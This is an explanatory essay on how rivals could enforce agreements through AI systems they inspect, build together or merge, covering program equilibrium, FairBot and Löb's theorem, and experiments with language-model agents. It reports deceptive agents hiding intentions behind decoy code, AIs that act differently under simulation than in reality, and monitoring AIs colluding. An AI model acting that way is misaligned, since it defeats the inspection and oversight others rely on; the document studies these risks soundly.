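# Enforceable agreements between rivals through AI systems they can inspect, build together or merge

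## Why can rivals not simply promise, and what could AI change?

Rival states, companies and factions often fail to reach agreements that would leave all of them better off, because at least one of them would gain by breaking the agreement later and has no way to rule that out in advance. Political scientists and economists call this a commitment problem. Within a country, courts and police solve much of it. Two firms can sign a contract because each expects a judge to hold the other to it, but great powers have no such judge.

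Since the 2000s a small number of researchers have asked whether advanced AI could enforce agreements between rivals when no court can. In their proposals, rivals who cannot trust each other's word rely on software that they can examine or that they built together. What that software would have to do depends on why promises fail, and most of the theory on that comes from the study of war.

### Why rivals fight when both would rather settle

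One old explanation is the security dilemma, described in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978). Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could seize German trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended. A promise to use them only in defense would not have removed this threat, because leaders change their minds and, as Jervis noted, cannot bind their successors.

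Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, found this incomplete because it does not explain why two frightened states fail to reach a settlement when both know that fighting is costly. In his example, two players divide $100. If they agree on a split, each keeps their share. Either can force a fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

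The same reasoning applies when one side is more likely to win. Suppose the whole prize is worth 1, A wins a war with probability p, and fighting leaves A worse off by a and B worse off by b. War is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. Both do better with any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b, which Fearon called the bargaining range. The range widens as a and b grow. The result rests on two mild assumptions: neither side likes risk for its own sake, and the prize can be divided.

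Fearon found two explanations for why even rational leaders still go to war, and the first is private information. If each player privately believes it is certain to win, each values the fight at $80, and no split of the $100 will satisfy both. Talking does not easily resolve this, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Sometimes a side cannot reveal its strength without losing some of it. Before the war of 1904, Japan had a better army and better intelligence than Russia thought, but telling the Russians how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

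The second explanation is the commitment problem. Fearon pictures two gunslingers who both prefer peace to an open gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a promise that the other should believe. Repeated dealings keep many people honest because a cheated party can retaliate, but they don't help here because the cheated party would be dead.

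Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gave commitment problems a larger role in explaining war. Private information is a poor explanation of long wars, since after a few years of fighting both sides usually know each other's strength well. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Powell instead explained war by shifts in power. Suppose A is weak now but will soon be strong, and B could attack while it is still ahead. A can offer B everything there is to divide this year, but B also cares about later years, and once A is strong it will have little reason to hand over what it promised. If the shift is large and fast enough, nothing A can credibly offer is worth as much to B as attacking today.

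In the simplest version of Powell's model, both states are fully informed and neither likes fighting. War destroys a fraction d of the prize, and A's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. If the states care enough about the future, they fight when Δ(1 − d) > d. For example, if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, they fight when A's chance of winning is expected to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

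A race for advanced AI could produce this kind of shift. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a United States that acquires powerful AI well before its adversaries. It could promise now not to threaten their survival, and stake its reputation on the promise. They call a commitment credible when adversaries believe the state will uphold it. But the penalty for breaking the promise, which looks heavy today, may look trivial once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. The country's intentions may also change as officials come and go or as dominance comes within reach. Patell and Guest still see some hope, because an adversary that is unsure whether such dominance is possible may need only modest reassurance to hold off from a preventive war.

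The same problem blocks less dramatic bargains. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), major states are reluctant to impose significant regulation on AI without credible assurance that their competitors will do the same.

### A die roll in place of a war

Some prizes cannot be divided, such as the throne of Spain, which only one prince can hold. Fearon, who mentions this example, allowed that such cases could in principle lead to war by themselves. Powell replied that the states could still draw lots, with each state's odds matching its chance of winning the war, and avoid the losses of fighting.

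The computer engineer Wei Dai gives an example in which two countries, A and B, both know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9 and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could instead roll a ten-sided die, with B submitting to A on nine of the faces and staying independent on the tenth. Each country would have the same chances as in the war and would save $1 trillion.

Without enforcement, A can still attack if the die favors B. A's army is as strong as it was before the roll, so A gains by attacking if it values B at more than about $1.1 trillion. In that case, B falls with probability 0.9 through the roll and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 through a war after winning the roll, or 0.99 in total. Agreeing to a procedure that looked fair has therefore reduced B's chance of survival from one in ten to one in a hundred.

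That figure assumes that B honors a losing roll, which is doubtful too. If B values its independence at more than $10 trillion, it does better to fight at these odds than to submit, even after losing the roll, so the roll doesn't settle the dispute. A could instead take B over with certainty and pay for the one-in-ten chance that B gave up, but once A controls B, it can take the payment back. Powell compares the situation to arbitration between two firms, which saves them the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards.

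### Bargaining, enforcement and verification

Bargaining, enforcement and verification are separate tasks. Bargaining means choosing among outcomes that all parties would accept, such as a $35 share or a $65 share in Fearon's game. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* follows the economist Thomas Schelling in applying the term to any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including litigation and diplomacy. Enforcement means making sure that the chosen outcome comes about and that nobody cheats. Verification means gaining evidence that another party, or its AI, matches what was agreed.

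In the die example, bargaining was easy because both countries knew the odds, but nothing enforced a deal. In real disputes, either bargaining or enforcement can fail. A married couple who trust each other can still argue about the dishes, which is a bargaining failure. Enforcement fails in large companies, which lose a great deal to shirking and infighting that most of the staff would happily agree to stop if the agreement would hold. The AI proposals mainly address enforcement, through verification. Dividing the gains is a separate and possibly harder problem.

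### What an AI has that a government lacks

States have sometimes created a higher authority to enforce agreements between them. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on great-power rivalry in an age of AI, gives the example of the American states, which handed control of hard power to a federal government. Rival great powers have never trusted a global institution enough to do the same. Any such institution is made up of people whose intentions outsiders cannot see and who will eventually be replaced.

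An AI can be copied exactly, unlike a government's cabinet. Most current systems are neural networks, which store what they learn in training in their weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how they turn an input into an output. An owner can give a rival a copy of the system by sharing the weights and the code to run them. The rival can then read the copy and test it in staged situations where betrayal would be advantageous. Both sides can also watch engineers build a new AI to a specification they agreed on beforehand. A written constitution is also a kind of specification, but it needs officials to carry it out.

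These advantages are real, but each is smaller than it first sounds. A rival can inspect an AI's weights, unlike a minister's thoughts, but seeing them is not enough to know how the system will behave. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, raises the possibility that AIs with very different training would understand each other less well than humans do, since humans share an evolutionary history. A rival may also doubt that the copy it received is the system in use. Software that can copy itself to other machines is harder to punish than a government with a territory. *Freeing Thucydides* replies that the evidence only has to be good enough to make the deal, with its remaining risk of cheating, better than the alternative. That seems right, but if being cheated means extinction, the evidence may still have to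 be very strong, even when the alternative is bad.

How far a rival can trust an AI's commitments also depends on who controls the AI. Its principal is the person, company or state it acts for. Developers have good safety reasons to want an AI that is corrigible, meaning that the people in charge can correct, change or shut it down. But corrigibility also makes the AI's commitments less reliable to a rival. If a president can order the AI retrained tomorrow, the rival can trust its commitment only about as much as the president's own.

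### Inspecting, building together, merging

In the least drastic proposal, each side keeps its own AI and lets the other side inspect it, so that each AI can make its cooperation depend on what the other will do. Game theorists have studied an idealized form of this called program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that can read one another and no player gains by submitting a different program. In some of the results summarized in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), the ability to simulate another agent makes cooperation possible where distrust was the only barrier, while in others it does harm by enabling new threats. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a version for states, in which AI agents carry out their principals' instructions except where these would breach a designated treaty. Other governments would still need evidence that the agents work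 that way.

A more ambitious idea is for the rivals to build an AI together and give it the power to enforce their bargain. In the die example, this AI would be strong enough to stop A from attacking after a bad roll and to make B submit after a losing one. The Center on Long-Term Risk survey describes a milder version, an arbiter that only checks whether the parties' commitments are sincere and does not punish anyone, which might be easier for them to accept. Because several parties of similar ability would build the AI, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it. However, an arbiter that could tell when its makers were deceiving it might need far more computing power than any of them has, and the gains from cooperation would have to be large enough to justify that.

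Merging goes further still by replacing the rival AIs with a single one. Members of SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and the far future, were discussing the idea by July 2008. There Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs with two corporations that want to cooperate. Corporations can trade, which requires haggling and contract enforcement, or merge, which requires continual effort to get managers and staff to serve the owners. Two AIs could avoid most of the work involved in either option by creating a third AI and transferring all their information and assets to it. The new AI would maximize a weighted average of their utility functions. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Present-day neural networks do not come with such a function written down, so the proposal assumes a lot about how future AIs will work.

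Dai found this attractive because the original AIs would need to verify the new one only once, while it was being built. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Minds that could not merge might get the same benefit by each rewriting itself to pursue one combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to confirm that everyone had done it. Dai noticed that this process might stall once everyone belonged to one of two blocs, because no third party would be left to confirm the final rewrite.

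## How does reading each other's programs make cooperation rational?

Game theorists have worked out mutual inspection in most detail for a very small case, the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as Fearon's gunfight. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. A player who cooperates loses 1, and the other player gains 3. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1.

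| Payoff to A | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| A defects | 3 | 0 |

A does better by defecting in either column, getting 3 instead of 2 in one and 0 instead of −1 in the other. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same holds for B, so two players who follow this reasoning each get 0 instead of the 2 they could both have had. A promise doesn't help because it doesn't change the payoffs.

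Leaving the choice to a computer doesn't help by itself either. If a program can only output "cooperate" or "defect", each player will write one that outputs "defect". Cooperation can become rational when each program can read the other before it acts.

### A game between programs

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a game in which each player writes and submits a program. Each program receives the other's text as input and outputs an action, and the players get the payoffs for those two actions. The game relies on John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

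A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the strategies are programs, so no player gains by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz named the concept, but others had found the central trick earlier. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces it to Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, and also credits Ariel Rubinstein's 1998 work.

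The argument for defection compares A's two actions while holding B's action fixed. This no longer works once B's program reads A's, because B's program may act differently if A submits a different program. A is therefore choosing between pairs of actions. Defecting against a cooperator still has a payoff of 3, but there may be no program A could write that would lead to that outcome.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

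The simplest program that achieves this compares its own text with the other program's. It cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. When both players submit this program, both cooperate and each gets 2.

If B submits any other program, the texts differ, so A's program defects and B gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating. B therefore can't gain by changing programs, and neither can A. This argument doesn't depend on trust, a future meeting or a judge.

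The weakness is that the texts must be identical. Critch (2016) pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one program makes the two versions defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Writing one in Python and the other in C++ has the same result. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compared a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to write the list in advance and check every entry.

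Looser comparisons of text are worse because they are easy to fool. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld described a tournament held around 2014 in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. As he remembered it, the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

Rivals who are already negotiating could agree to run the same program. But they would then lose much of the appeal of inspection, which lets each side keep its own AI. For programs with different designs to cooperate, each has to respond to what the other does, regardless of how the other is written.

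### Cooperating on proof

An obvious way to do this is to run the other program and copy what it does. But if both programs do so, neither finishes, because each starts by running the other, which starts by running the first, and so on.

FairBot, a program designed by Barasz and colleagues, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, rather than running that program to find out. It cooperates if there is a proof and defects if there isn't. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about computer programs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so its owner never ends up with −1.

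Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, but this is much less obvious because each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other committing first. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report putting a version of this problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who had around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% predicted that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect.

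The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It says that if a set of axioms can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, then the axioms can also prove P itself. Consistent axioms can therefore prove the quoted sentence only for statements they can prove anyway. This is surprising because it seems that any trustworthy set of axioms should be able to prove that sentence for every statement, including false ones. The logician Raymond Smullyan, whom Critch and colleagues cite, illustrated the theorem with a cure that depends on the patient believing in it. A patient who reasons correctly about such a cure will come to believe in it, and so it will work.

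The argument that two FairBots cooperate, which Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev, works even if the programs have different text. Let X be the statement "program 1 cooperates with program 2" and Y the statement "program 2 cooperates with program 1".

1. Program 2 cooperates if it finds a proof of X. So if X has a proof, Y is true. In the same way, if Y has a proof, X is true.
2. Anyone who has a proof of "X and Y" can extract a proof of X and a proof of Y. So if "X and Y" has a proof, then X and Y are both true.
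3. Steps 1 and 2 use only what is written in the two programs, so the axioms can prove them. This is the premise of Löb's theorem, with "X and Y" in the place of P.
4. By the theorem, "X and Y" has a proof. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so both cooperate.

The result can still seem to come from nothing. Critch and colleagues sketch how the theorem works. Logicians can construct a sentence that refers to itself and amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, the programs will cooperate". Suppose it has a proof. Then the axioms can also prove that it has one, and combining the two proofs yields a proof that the programs will cooperate. The programs find that proof and cooperate. So if the sentence has a proof, the programs cooperate, which is what the sentence asserts. This reasoning proves the sentence, so the programs do cooperate. The self-reference replaces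 the endless chain in which each program reasons about the other's reasoning.

FairBot as described is not quite a program, because no procedure can determine for every statement whether a proof exists. Critch dealt with this by limiting the search to proofs of at most k characters, and proved a version of Löb's theorem for these searches. If k is large enough, two limited FairBots still cooperate, even if their limits differ. If k is too small, the search may fail to prove even simple facts. A search limited to ten characters can't prove that a program consisting of the single instruction "defect" will defect. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, would be more than enough for that proof.

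If a program looks for a proof by trying every string of symbols in alphabetical order, the search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. The theorem holds for any search order, so a program could start with the known proof of mutual cooperation and finish almost at once. But the details of that proof depend on how each side wrote its program. Critch and colleagues left open how much two programs could differ and still find the proof on an ordinary computer.

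### Giving the benefit of the doubt

FairBot defects unless it can prove that the other side will cooperate. A program could instead cooperate unless it can prove that the other side will defect. Critch and colleagues proved that two such programs defect against each other if their searches are long enough, even though their rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's. The argument above still works when "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped throughout, because logically they are only labels. It then shows that there is a proof of mutual defection, which both programs find and act on.

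Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to human institutions. Two rivals may be at peace mainly because neither understands the other well enough to be sure the other will attack. If each would strike once it was sure, opening their files to each other could start the conflict they feared. Critch and colleagues recommend that institutions change their default behavior before they become more transparent. Ministries don't search for formal proofs, so this is an analogy and not a consequence of the theorem. But it is a good reason not to assume that more inspection always makes rivals safer.

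Another possible flaw in FairBot, though a less serious one, is that it cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, and gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the unconditional cooperator.

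Oesterheld was less sure that it is wise to exploit a program that always cooperates. Someone who knows the theory might sometimes submit an unconditional cooperator and otherwise submit a program that cooperates only with programs that would have cooperated with the unconditional one. A program that exploited the unconditional cooperator would then end up worse off. Oesterheld granted that many entries in real tournaments are simply badly written, and that a player who wants to win should exploit them. Rival states could expect more careful opponents.

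### Cooperating on simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) returns to the idea of running the other program and gives a simple way to stop the endless loop. With some small probability ε, the program cooperates without checking the opponent's program. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with its own text as the input, and copies its action.

When two such programs meet, program 1 will probably simulate program 2, which will probably simulate program 1, and so on. The chain has a chance ε of stopping at each level, so it eventually stops, after roughly 1/ε levels on average, or about a hundred if ε is 0.01. The program at the bottom cooperates without simulating its opponent, the one above it copies that move, and so on up to the top. The two real programs therefore always cooperate, even though each has only a small chance of cooperating without running a simulation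 first. Oesterheld likens the design to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the earlier rounds take place only in simulation.

It remains to check that nobody gains by submitting something else. Suppose A uses Oesterheld's program and B submits a program that cooperates with it with probability p. Let q be the probability that A's program cooperates. With probability ε it does so outright, and with probability 1 − ε it copies a simulation of B's program, which cooperates with probability p. So

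q = ε + (1 − ε)p.

B receives 3 whenever A's program cooperates and pays 1 whenever its own program does. On average B therefore earns

3q − p = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

If ε is below 2/3, the number multiplying p is positive, so B's payoff rises the more often it cooperates, reaching 2 if it always does. With ε at 0.1, for example, a program that always defects gets 0.3. If ε is above 2/3, A's program cooperates so often without simulating B's that B gets more by defecting. The simulation and the real run may use different random numbers, so B's program may act differently in each. That doesn't affect the result, because B's average payoff depends only on the two probabilities.

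This design needs no proofs, which may be its main advantage. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, whereas running one is easy. Filan objected that the simulated back-and-forth seems wasteful. Oesterheld replied that software could often recognize the pattern and skip to the result.

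The two approaches also work with each other. Oesterheld's note on compatibility proves that FairBot and the simulating program cooperate when they meet, as do several variants. FairBot can prove that if it cooperates, the simulating program will too. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that the simulating program will cooperate, so it cooperates as well. Rivals would therefore not have to agree on a method, as long as neither insisted that the other's program be an exact copy of its own.

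### Which bargains can programs sustain?

Programs can sustain outcomes other than mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, named after similar results about repeated games. He showed that for any set of average payoffs that meets two conditions, there is a program equilibrium that produces it. The players must be able to reach those payoffs by some choice of strategies, including random ones, and each player must get at least its guaranteed minimum. That minimum is the payoff a player can secure even when all the others try to hold its payoff down. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is 0.

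The proof extends the exact-copy program. The common text lists each player's part of the bargain and how the others will punish that player for deviating. Each program compares the other texts with its own and, if they all match, carries out its part of the bargain. If one player's text differs, the remaining programs punish that player, who then gets no more than the guaranteed minimum and so gains nothing by deviating. In a repeated game, the same threat works through later rounds. Programs that read each other can make it work in a single encounter, which the gunslingers had no way to do.

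Programs can commit to threats as well as to fair deals, so some of the bargains are very lopsided. Oesterheld gave Filan an example of an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first earns 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 and the second earns 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. The second player could cooperate as rarely as one time in three, which would leave the first with 0. The first player can't do better by submitting a different program, because the second player's program would then always defect.

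The theorem therefore shows that the players can enforce a bargain in this setting, but it doesn't determine which one they will choose. In Fearon's game, it would support any split that gives each side at least $30. If each player writes a program that accepts only that player's favorite terms, the programs' texts won't match and both will carry out punishments. Two programs that always defect also remain an equilibrium.

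Simulation is harder with more than two players. With three, each program would have to simulate two others, each of which would simulate two more, and the simulations multiply faster than they stop unless ε is at least one half. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the simulated programs the same list of random numbers, so that every branch ends at the same depth. If the players have a public source of random numbers, such programs can sustain any reachable bargain that leaves everyone strictly above their minimum.

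Cooper and colleagues proved that, without a public source of random numbers, simulation can't sustain all the bargains that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Suppose two countries have to act together to punish a third, which cheats occasionally and at random. Each simulates the third country using its own random numbers, so one may see cheating and punish while the other sees none and goes on cooperating.

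### What the theorems take for granted

All of these results assume that the program a player reads is the one that runs. Tennenholtz could assume this because a single shared computer receives and runs both programs. Rival states have no such computer. If B shows A a program that cooperates with copies and then runs one that defects, B gets 3 and A gets −1, the same as if A had cooperated without inspecting anything. Reading the code helps A only if A also has good evidence of what B's machines are running.

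The program also has to be simple enough for the other side to reason about. Tennenholtz's programs contain no loops, so they always finish. FairBot defects against a cooperative program if its code is too complicated to analyze, which gives people a reason to write clear code. Critch and colleagues slightly relaxed the requirement of certainty. In one variant, each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. Both then cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 0.95. But each program still needs a proof. Filan suggested that the proofs stand in for less formal but well-founded beliefs. Oesterheld agreed, but this interpretation requires something like Löb's theorem to hold for such beliefs, and Filan was not sure that it does.

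Simulation removes the need for proofs only if the simulated program behaves as the real one would. In Oesterheld's model, the program receives the same input in both cases, so it can't tell them apart. An AI that could recognize a simulation might cooperate there and defect in reality, which would again earn its owner 3. A rival also may not have a full copy to run. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call full transparency a strong assumption in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, since outsiders can often only send questions to a deployed model and look at its answers. The theorems don't establish how much anyone can learn about real models by reading or testing them, which is an empirical question.

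Critch and colleagues defend the assumption of transparency by pointing out that ordinary game theory also assumes some. Players can reach a Nash equilibrium in a single encounter only if each has a good idea of what the other will do. If they can understand each other that well, they could perhaps use the same channels to reveal commitments and do better. This is a fair reply to economists, but less reassuring when rivals have secrets to protect. Oesterheld mentioned that trading firms already let algorithms make decisions on both sides of a deal, and generally keep them hidden because one firm's gain is another's loss. A military AI's code might reveal as much as Japan's war plan would have in 1904.

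Finally, the argument assumes that no player can replace its program after the other has read it. B can still update its AI if A's program reads the new version before acting. The equilibrium argument then applies to the update as it did to the original, so B gains nothing by making it worse. The danger is that B changes its program after A last reads it but before both sides act. There is no such gap when two programs run on one computer, but between two states it could last months, and a government that can order its AI retrained could do so at any point in that time.

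## What happens when AI systems play games with their code in view?

The theorems on program equilibrium describe ideal programs that never misread each other's code. Researchers have also tested what learning algorithms and language models do in such games, how much each side needs to see, and whether contracts or mediators work as well as inspection.

### Reading a strategy from its code

To respond to a rival's program, a language model has to understand it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this on 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public library and averaging 76 lines. A model had to predict from each program's code whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to get the right answers.

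A class name such as "TitForTat" could reveal how a program behaves, so Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner made one version of the code without comments or meaningful class names, and another in which random strings replaced almost every name. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, predicted correctly 88.0% of the time on the first version and 84.2% on the second, so it was mostly following the logic of the code. Some weaker models did no better than a coin flip when they had to answer at once, but improved a lot when they could reason first. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict.

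A rival would want to know more than this, because a program that behaves well toward an unconditional cooperator might still exploit a more complicated opponent. Being wrong about one program in eight is also a poor basis for a treaty. And the programs were short pieces of Python, which are far easier to read than a neural network's weights.

The models that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested came out in 2024 and 2025, and newer models can handle much longer formal texts. For a 2026 paper by Duclaux and colleagues, agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of a 159,000-line formal proof about programs that read each other. The error rate on short programs has probably fallen since the 2025 test.

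### When language models write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents, all based on the open-weight model Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds. Between matches, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new program. The programs could also read each other's current code during play.

The agents played either the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. Players gain 1 point for each coin they take, whatever its color, and lose 2 points whenever the opponent takes a coin of their color. They cooperate by leaving coins of the other player's color alone.

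Selfish agents were told only to maximize their own score. Cooperative agents were told to do so cooperatively and without deception, and deceptive agents could mislead the opponent where that helped. Over ten runs, all three types scored best against cooperative agents. The selfish and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. Selfish agents were strongest in the Coin Game, while results in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied by pairing.

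The instructions also affected the code. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defenses against the opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents most often tried to exploit a weakness, and only they used feints with any frequency. One noticed that its opponent in the Coin Game followed a simple rule, and planned to predict the opponent's next step and hide this behind a decoy function and a misleading comment. The program it delivered had neither, so a careful reader could have found the prediction step despite the bland function names. A more capable agent might hide its intentions better.

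Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which agent types with above-average scores became more common. In the Coin Game, selfish agents took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable.

Reading code may have had little to do with the cooperation in these games. The programs analyzed their opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved toward short programs resembling tit for tat, which needs only the opponent's past moves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report no comparison with games in which the code was hidden, so repeated play alone could explain the cooperation.

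A smaller experiment of theirs relied more directly on code. They told DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without letting the writers of the two programs coordinate. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated on 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, a program cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. The programs didn't need to be exact copies, but the instructions suggested checks that can be fooled, such as counting how often "DEFECT" appears in the other program. The winner of the tournament that Oesterheld described had fooled checks of this kind, but no program in this experiment was trying to do so.

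### A machine-checked result about proof-based programs

Programs that look for proofs are harder to fool. Critch and colleagues had left open what happens when FairBot and the more lenient program, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, play each other with the same limit on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues proved that FairBot defects and the lenient program cooperates, so FairBot's owner gets 3 and the other owner gets −1.

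1. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code produces the lenient program, and the reverse is also true. The proof system treats the two words alike, so the same swap turns any proof into another valid proof of equal length.
2. Swapping the words in both programs therefore reverses both of their actions. But in this match, it only makes the two programs trade places. The lenient program must therefore do the opposite of whatever FairBot does.
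3. So one cooperates and the other defects. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

The lenient rule thus does badly against FairBot as well as against itself, which strengthens the case for demanding evidence of cooperation first.

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, software that verifies every step of a proof. They settled 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about how long a proof must be to show that a search for another proof fails.

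Duclaux and colleagues then used the same payoffs to study a library of eight programs: FairBot, the lenient program, an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector and four programs that simulate how their opponent treats other programs. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium. But when they simulated populations in which higher-earning programs spread, all 1,000 random starting mixes ended in full cooperation, and FairBot survived in every one. Unconditional cooperators also survived in most runs, since the programs that exploit them had died out.

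The result held up fairly well under changes that Duclaux and colleagues made to the setup. When they added two spoiler programs, one of which cooperates with everyone except FairBot, 97.5% of populations still reached full cooperation. Two of the undecided pairings were in the original library, and under the opposite assumption about them, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation. These results depend on a small, hand-picked set of programs, and real rivals could submit others.

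### How much does each side need to see?

In a second model, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program only a set of probabilities for which of the eight programs it was facing. They defined transparency as the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They also varied how cautious the programs were. At a caution level of 0.8, a program cooperates only if it is at least 80% likely to be facing a program it would cooperate with if it were certain of its opponent's identity.

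Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. At caution 0.8 and transparency 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At transparency 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. This level of transparency is roughly equivalent to narrowing eight possibilities down to three. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was possible. In the first row, programs are hard to tell apart if they act alike, and in the second, if they have similar code.

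| Caution | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about behavior | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Information about code | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

Rivals with a lot to lose would presumably be cautious, so they would need to see most of what there is to see. The sharp thresholds also depend on the assumption about the undecided pairings. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but so do some separate ranges of low transparency. Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about too much cooperation, because AIs that are supposed to monitor each other might collude.

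The kind of information matters as well as the amount, because evidence is useful only if it changes when a player decides to cheat. Suppose each player can replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but takes any action the player likes. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, if players don't choose their programs at random, the possible outcomes are then exactly those of the ordinary game without inspection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection.

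Players may need very little information about each other to cooperate. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies players who see only a single number for how different their two policies are. It proves that, with a suitable measure of difference, this number can support the same cooperative outcomes as full transparency.

In their simplest example, each player chooses a threshold and cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than that. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate and get 2. Suppose B lowers its threshold to 1 − x, where x is at most one half. The gap is now x, so A cooperates with probability 1 − x and B with probability 1 − 2x. With the payoffs used above, B earns

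3(1 − x) − (1 − 2x) = 2 − x.

B therefore loses by trying to cheat, because defecting more often makes it look less like A, and A then defects more often too.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also showed that similarity can rule out some lopsided bargains. In symmetric games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, and under certain conditions on the similarity measure, any equilibrium gives the players equal payoffs unless another equilibrium is better for both. A player who was getting less could copy the other's policy. But real rivals are seldom in symmetric positions, and they would need a source they both trust to tell them how similar they are.

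### Can AI systems learn to cooperate this way?

A cooperative equilibrium is useful only if training reaches it. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, tested simple agents that could predict each other's move in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and adjusted their strategies after each game. Only the simplest learners, which treat the opponent's strategy as fixed, failed to reach cooperation, although Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite this work as showing that transparent learning agents in general do not reach it.

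Those learners ended up defecting. Even when Hutter started them close to Oesterheld's simulating program, cooperation began to decay after a few hundred steps. Against an opponent that usually reciprocates but sometimes acts at random, cooperating unconditionally scores slightly higher than reciprocating, because it avoids chains of retaliation. Each learner therefore drifted toward unconditional cooperation, which gave its opponent less reason to cooperate.

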